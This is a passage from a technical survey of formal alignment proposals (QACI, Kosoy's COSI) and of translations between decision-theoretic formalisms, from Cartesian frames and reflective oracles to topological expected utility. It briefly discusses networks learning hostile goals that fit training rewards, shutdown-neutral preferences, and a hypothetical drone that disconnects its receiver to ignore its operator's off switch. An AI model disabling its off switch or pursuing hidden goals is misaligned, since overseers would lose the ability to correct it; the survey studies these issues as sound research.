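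The proponents reply that a specification defines what to aim for, not how to compute it. Kosoy points out that practical algorithms come close to the Bayes-optimal policy in small decision processes without tracking every hypothesis. Leake is hopeful because even a human can make some useful guesses about which actions QACI would favour. In the discussion of the 2021 talk, Ku says a real AI could use rough methods and ordinary data about people, as long as it has an accurate concept of what it is approximating.

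This is a reasonable reply to the claim that uncomputable definitions are useless, but it leaves a practical gap. Engineers improve an approximation by comparing it with correct answers. They could check an AI's predictions of how a person answers real questions, but not its guess about the result of a long chain of imagined ones. Such guesses must also be accurate in unfamiliar situations. *Alignment proposal*, which describes a scheme that relies on imitating people, concedes that current methods do not imitate them faithfully enough for this. It adds that AI that cannot generalize to new situations is also much less dangerous. But AI might become able to do harm before it can predict people well.

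### Trained networks

The most capable AI systems today are trained neural networks, and they follow none of these designs. Orthogonal's plan has two parts. The first is to find a formal goal that would lead to a good world, and the second is to build an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. QACI addresses only the first. A developer can reward a network for behaviour that scores well on a formula, but the network may learn a different goal that fits the same rewards.

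COSI is supposed to handle this problem too. Kosoy considers it the only protocol with an account of how to keep hostile goals from forming inside the learner. That account treats such goals as hypotheses in the learner's prior, and the defence is to give the learner a prior like the user's. But nobody can write down the prior of a large neural network, so even a proof of the agreement conjecture would not show that the network is safe.

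Kosoy's response is to also work on the theory of learning. The finished algorithm might or might not resemble deep learning. One of the main projects of the group, CORAL, studies how learners exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts. In the group's funding proposal, Kosoy suggests that this work could explain why deep learning generalizes, or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. If the alternative were slower or weaker than ordinary networks, few developers would switch, and Kosoy acknowledges that COSI may have some such disadvantage.

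Formal goals might also be useful without a new kind of AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to explain trained networks mathematically, and needs, among other things, "something to align to", a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if it is slow and impractical to compute. QACI's expression has roughly that form. But developers would still need a way to estimate the scores during training, and someone would have to show that high scores are good.

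Progress on the protocols has been slow. In 2023 Kosoy classed COSI as an informal model. The plan was to solve the basic problems of agency, then study a toy version, then a version that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped for a century, and only then a practical one. Dropping the monotonicity constraint has since removed what Kosoy considered COSI's biggest problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole learning-theoretic agenda had the equivalent of three full-time researchers. The results it lists concern the foundations, such as regret bounds and physicalism, and none is an alignment theorem for COSI. When Orthogonal was founded, with QACI as its main project, it expected to make significant progress within months to years.

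Kosoy nevertheless thinks that a full superintelligence may be easier to align than the restricted systems others have proposed. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy explains that the evidence of its alignment would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions agree with computational experiments and with sciences such as physics and evolutionary biology. CORAL hopes eventually to build a superintelligence based on some version of COSI. It intends to do this only once the theory is far more developed, experiments on smaller models support it, and further delay is infeasible because other projects are about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause.

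## How the formalisms translate into one another

Kosoy's protocol combines a theory of hypotheses about the universe, a measure of agency and a bargaining rule from game theory. Combining accounts this way requires knowing whether an "agent" or a "utility" in one is the same object in another. Many of the accounts share a form, and some reduce exactly to others, though each reduction loses something.

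### Maps from pairs to outcomes

A Cartesian frame, a two-player game and Garrabrant's space of agents are all functions of two arguments.

| | Form | The two sides | What the map must respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartesian frame** | $A\times E\to W$ | An agent's options and its environment's | Nothing: any table of worlds will do |
| **Two-player game** | $A\times B\to\mathbb R^2$ | Each player's strategies | Both players' payoffs |
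| **Space of agents** | $X\times X\to[0,1]$ | The same agents twice | Continuity: similar agents act and are treated similarly |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* shows that a frame becomes a game when each side's utility function is applied to the world in each cell. Suppose the drone with the off switch scores 1 for a delivery, and its operator scores 1 if the switch still works. If the drone disconnects its receiver, the payoffs are (1, 0) whether or not the operator presses the switch. These two cells contain different worlds in the frame but the same payoffs in the game, so the game no longer shows that the drone ignored a command.

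Writing a game played in turns as a single table also loses the order of moves. Garrabrant describes much of the work on frames as an attempt to recover that order from the table. Less is lost if we leave out preferences. Mathematicians call tables like these Chu spaces. In *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, Vannucci (2024) proves that three standard kinds of game form correspond exactly to families of Chu spaces with yes-or-no entries, including the structure-preserving maps between them.

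The space of agents is harder to translate. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same if they lead to the same world in every column. In a space of agents, two agents may have the same policy while other agents treat them differently, because each agent is a column as well as a row. If we merged the duplicate rows, rows and columns would no longer match, and Lawvere's proof, in which an agent meets its own copy, would not work.

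### When the columns depend on the row

All three forms let the two sides vary independently, which Newcomb's problem does not allow. Its usual table has a row for each choice and a column for each state of the opaque box. If the predictor is perfect, only two of the four cells can occur. But in the frame, an agent that takes one box cannot ensure the \$1,000,000, because the box is empty in one column.

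One can repair the table by changing the columns. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a class of problems in which parts of the environment, the "dependants", have policies that depend on the agent's own policy $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_j=F_j(\pi_0).$$

A column can then be a rule $F$ instead of a fixed state of the box. Four rules involve no randomness: always fill the box, never fill it, fill it only for one-boxers, or fill it only for two-boxers. If the agent knows the third rule applies, the table has one column, and taking one box ensures the \$1,000,000. A causal decision theorist will still want the columns to be the contents of the box. A frame can represent either view, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

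The dependence also affects learning. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and collaborators that agents who learn a value for each action can settle only on *ratifiable* policies, meaning that no other action looks better once the environment has responded to the policy. Suppose the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the probability that the agent takes one box. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time averages \$990,000 when it takes one and \$991,000 when it takes both. It therefore learns to take both more often, and ends up with little more than \$1,000. This would not happen if the predictor foresaw each individual act, because taking one box would then earn more every time.

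### An assistance game as one agent's problem

When a person adapts to a robot, the person's behaviour depends on the robot's plan, so the robot's problem is no longer an ordinary decision process. In an example from Malik and colleagues, a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step the person and the robot can each add one ingredient or nothing. If the person ignored the robot, the robot could treat the person as part of its environment, with the recipe the person wants as a hidden state. But a person who expects the robot to learn from the first ingredient will choose it partly to inform the robot.

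Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get around this by imagining a coordinator who directs both players without knowing the recipe. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule for the person, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomato if you want soup". Each hidden state is a pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. Every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart for the coordinator with the same total reward. This translation works because $\theta$ is the only private information. When two cooperating agents both keep receiving private observations, general methods take doubly exponential time.

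With two recipes and four actions each for the person and the robot, the coordinator has $4^2\times4=64$ possible moves at every step. Malik and colleagues reduce this to the robot's four actions. The robot's plan already specifies how it will respond to each ingredient, so the planner can calculate what the person would do instead of listing every rule the person might follow.

The reduction leaves out the problem of coordination. Both recipes need bread and meat. If the robot waits for one step, the person could start with bread to mean "sandwich" and meat to mean "soup", or the other way round, and both conventions work equally well. A coordinator picks one for both of them, but a real person and a real robot might pick different ones and cook the wrong meal.

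### Values as expected values of observations

The drone's customer cares where the parcel lands, but the drone has only its history $h$ of observations and actions. A designer can replace a utility $u$ over worlds $w$ with a utility over histories:

$$\tilde u(h)=\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\big[u(w)\mid h\big].$$

An agent that maximizes expected utility under the prior $P$ ranks policies the same way with $\tilde u$ as with $u$, because each policy has the same expected value under both. A preference about the parcel also has to be expressed as a utility over observations before it can be written as a goal distribution, because Levine's translation, $u=\sum_t\log g(x_t)$, applies only to utilities of that kind.

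*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three losses, which together make up Kosoy's *value ontology* problem. One concerns guarantees about the actual world. After a grey image, dropping the parcel has a $\tilde u$ of about −11, though its actual value is either 10 or −100. Suppose a customer's yard looks grey on every flight, the drone learns nothing else about it, and dropping the parcel there would actually be worth 10. The drone turns back each time, which is optimal for $\tilde u$, but the customer loses 10 each time. A theorem that the drone has low regret for $\tilde u$ would be true but would not help this customer.

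The translation may also make computation harder. A learning algorithm might exploit the fact that the original $u$ depends only on where the parcel lands, but the same algorithm may not work for $\tilde u$, which depends on everything in the history that bears on the drone's belief. Finally, drones with different sensors have no common set of histories over which to compare their goals, a problem that Kosoy's physicalist agents avoid.

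### An equilibrium as a fixed point

Suppose the two drones in the corridor each get 1 if exactly one of them gives way and 0 otherwise. If the second gives way with probability $b$, the first gets $1-b$ on average by giving way and $b$ by flying on. The first should give way when $b$ is below one half and fly on when it is above. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the map from a pair of strategies to the best responses to them. In the three equilibria of this game, only the first drone gives way, only the second does, or each gives way with probability one half.

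Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, connect this to the decisions of single agents. Each player is a program with two actions, 1 and 0, and utilities between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether a coin with bias

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathbb E[u(1)]-\mathbb E[u(0)]\big)$$

lands heads more than half the time, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. For the first drone, with giving way as action 1, the bias is $1-b$. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to these questions obey the rules for a reflective oracle, and every equilibrium of the game comes from some such oracle. The other players need no special status in the theory, because each player treats them as part of its environment and chooses by causal decision theory.

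The translation also works in reverse. Given a suitable finite set of $n$ questions about programs that each consult the oracle at most $B$ times, one can construct a game with $n(2B+1)$ players whose equilibria give correct answers. For a program that asks about its own output and returns the opposite, three players are enough. An ordinary algorithm for finding equilibria can therefore compute the oracle's answers to such a finite set of questions.

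This reduction builds the choice of equilibrium into the oracle. If each drone consults an oracle for the equilibrium in which that drone gives way, both give way and get 0. Kosoy objects that requiring a common oracle amounts to central coordination of the agents' designs. This is much the same assumption as the coordinator in the assistance game.

Learning weakens a different assumption, that the players know one another's strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) combines a game with the other players' strategies into a single environment for the remaining player, as in AIXI's setting. A Bayesian player can learn this environment if its prior gives the others' actual strategies some weight. It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.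 Reflective oracles provide one that includes every computable strategy, though the players still have to share an oracle. Even when the players don't know which computable game they are in, agents that use Thompson sampling converge to play in which nobody could gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. The strategies are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely, but it may never be possible to tell how close the approximation is.

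### Expected utility with continuous acts

Garrabrant's agents have continuous policies, whereas the usual theory of expected utility lets an agent choose any function. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences over *acts*, which are functions from states of the world to outcomes. Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with topological constraints*, ask how much of this derivation still holds if only continuous acts are feasible. For example, whatever settings a delivery drone uses, how far its parcel lands from the target may vary continuously with the wind.

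The restriction removes Savage's main tool, splicing two acts together. To compare $\alpha$ and $\beta$ given that the wind is above 10 metres per second, Savage has the agent compare two spliced acts. One equals $\alpha$ above 10, the other equals $\beta$ above 10, and the two are identical below it. A spliced act usually jumps at 10, so it is not feasible. The perfect matcher in Matching Pennies is also a spliced policy, with its switch at one half.

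Pivato and Vergopoulos therefore replace the single ranking of all acts with a separate ranking $\succeq_R$ for each event $R$ the agent could observe. In place of splicing, they require that, for any two acts on separate events, the second act can be replaced by one that is equally good on its event and joins continuously with the first act. The drone can meet this condition by changing its settings gradually near 10 and making up for the difference elsewhere. The condition fails if the only feasible acts are polynomials, because a polynomial's values on a small interval determine it everywhere.

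The observable events are also fewer. A thermometer that rounds to whole degrees may show 24 or 25 when the temperature is exactly 24.5, so the agent cannot observe which side of that boundary the temperature is on. Pivato and Vergopoulos represent each reading by a *regular open* set, which equals the interior of its closure. An example is the interval from 23.5 to 24.5 without its endpoints. To form the event "24 or 25", we join the intervals for the two readings and add the point between them, 24.5.

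Six axioms then replace Savage's. One of them, separability, says that if two acts are equally good given $D$, the agent's ranking of them given "$D$ or $E$" matches its ranking given $E$, where $D$ and $E$ are separate events. For a compact state space, preferences that meet the richness condition satisfy the axioms exactly when there are probabilities $\nu$ and a continuous utility function $u$ such that

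$$\alpha\succeq_R\beta\iff\int_R u(\alpha(s))\,d\nu(s)\ \ge\ \int_R u(\beta(s))\,d\nu(s).$$

The probabilities are unique, and $u$ is unique up to the usual rescaling. However, $\nu$ assigns probability zero to every boundary and need not be countably additive.

A second representation of the same preferences uses ordinary probabilities and allows boundaries to have positive probability. Suppose a sensor reports only whether a crosswind comes from the left or the right. The drone gives each side a probability of 0.4 and dead calm, the boundary between them, a probability of 0.2. It treats the sensor as showing "left" in a quarter of calm cases. The probability of a "left" reading is then 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, and after that reading the drone still gives calm a probability of 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11. The axioms also determine what share of a boundary's probability goes to each reading,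 unless that probability is zero.

The axioms also imply that no observable event has probability zero. If an agent obeys them and its instruments can detect highways, it can't give zero probability to a highway being below the drone, as the faulty map did. It might still give the highway a probability too small to matter.

"Observe" means different things in Pivato and Vergopoulos's theory and in Cartesian frames. In a frame, an agent can observe an event if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the event occurs and the second when it doesn't. An agent limited to continuous acts therefore cannot observe whether the wind is above 10 in a frame, because switching between two continuous acts at 10 can produce a discontinuous one. In Pivato and Vergopoulos's theory it can, because observing means reading an instrument and then ranking acts in light of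 the result.

*Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception* (2018), a companion paper, describes a doctor who can measure two kinds of cholesterol separately. The readings place one between 7.45 and 8.55 and the other between 10.2 and 11.8. The right treatment depends on whether the total is below 20, which these readings leave open. In this theory, an agent's beliefs assign probabilities only to events that its instruments can define, but its utility still applies to outcomes, such as the patient's health, rather than to observations. The theory still treats the state as independent of the act, so it does not cover Newcomb's problem.

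*Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) also changes the logic. The truth value of "the agent prefers A to B" is an open set, such as all wind speeds below 10, so the statement need not be either true or false. Prasad proves a version of the expected utility theorem in this setting.

### The accounts side by side

| Account | What is primitive | Where values live | How the boundary is drawn | What is proved | What people can compute or measure today |
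|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility maximizers, including AIXI** | A world-model, or a prior over programs | Complete trajectories; for AIXI, its rewards | Only actions and observations cross it | Preferences that meet four axioms have a utility function; AIXI is optimal on average | Best policies in small decision processes; utilities that predict language models' stated choices |
| **Preferences between same-length trajectories** | Incomplete preferences | Rankings within each length | As above, with a time of shutdown | Under further conditions, the agent makes no sacrifice to affect its shutdown | Language models trained partway towards this |
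| **Active predictors** | A goal distribution and a family of beliefs | Observations | Sensors and motors | Without the information term, the same choices as expected utility | Approximate beliefs in large worlds |
| **Cartesian frames** | A table of worlds | Nowhere, until someone adds utilities | Any division into two sides | No agent observes what it controls | An agent's powers in a finite table |
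| **Measures of agency** | A policy | The goal that best explains the policy | The observer picks variables, or takes the policy as given | Bounds on how scores relate or depend on the language used | Maximum-entropy scores in small grids; ADAM is uncomputable |
| **Functional decision theory** | A graph of what depends on which computations | Outcomes | The agent is a function that may run in several places | Answers to puzzles whose graph is given | Toy problems |
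| **Infra-Bayesianism** | Sets of distributions | Outcomes; in the physicalist version, computations | Fixed; the physicalist version has no privileged viewpoint | Regret bounds, but none for physicalist agents | Agents for small one-round problems |
| **Spaces of agents** | A space and a map to policies | Nowhere, until someone adds payoffs | Each agent observes another whole | No manifold works; reflective oracles exist | Whether a small set of mutual predictions is consistent |
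| **Program games** | Source code | A payoff table | Code crosses it before anyone acts | FairBots cooperate, given enough proof length | Machine-checked results for pairs of programs; simulation-based play |
| **Assistance games** | A shared payoff and a prior | A parameter only the human knows | Between the human and the machine | Reduction to one agent's problem; deference under stated assumptions | A building game with over $10^{400}$ possible goals |
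| **Aggregation** | Individual utilities or rankings | In each person, then in the group | Someone decides who counts | Harsanyi's, Arrow's and Chichilnisky's theorems | Voting rules; conflicts between rankings |
| **Topological expected utility** | A ranking of continuous acts for each observable event | Outcomes | Instruments determine the observable events | Unique beliefs, and utility up to scale | Expected utilities, once someone supplies beliefs and a utility function |
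| **Alignment protocols** | A prior over universes, or a causal model of one | An inferred utility, a written answer or a brain's own standards | The AI or its designers locate the person inside the model | No theorem that the AI is aligned | Parts of the code; no full specification |
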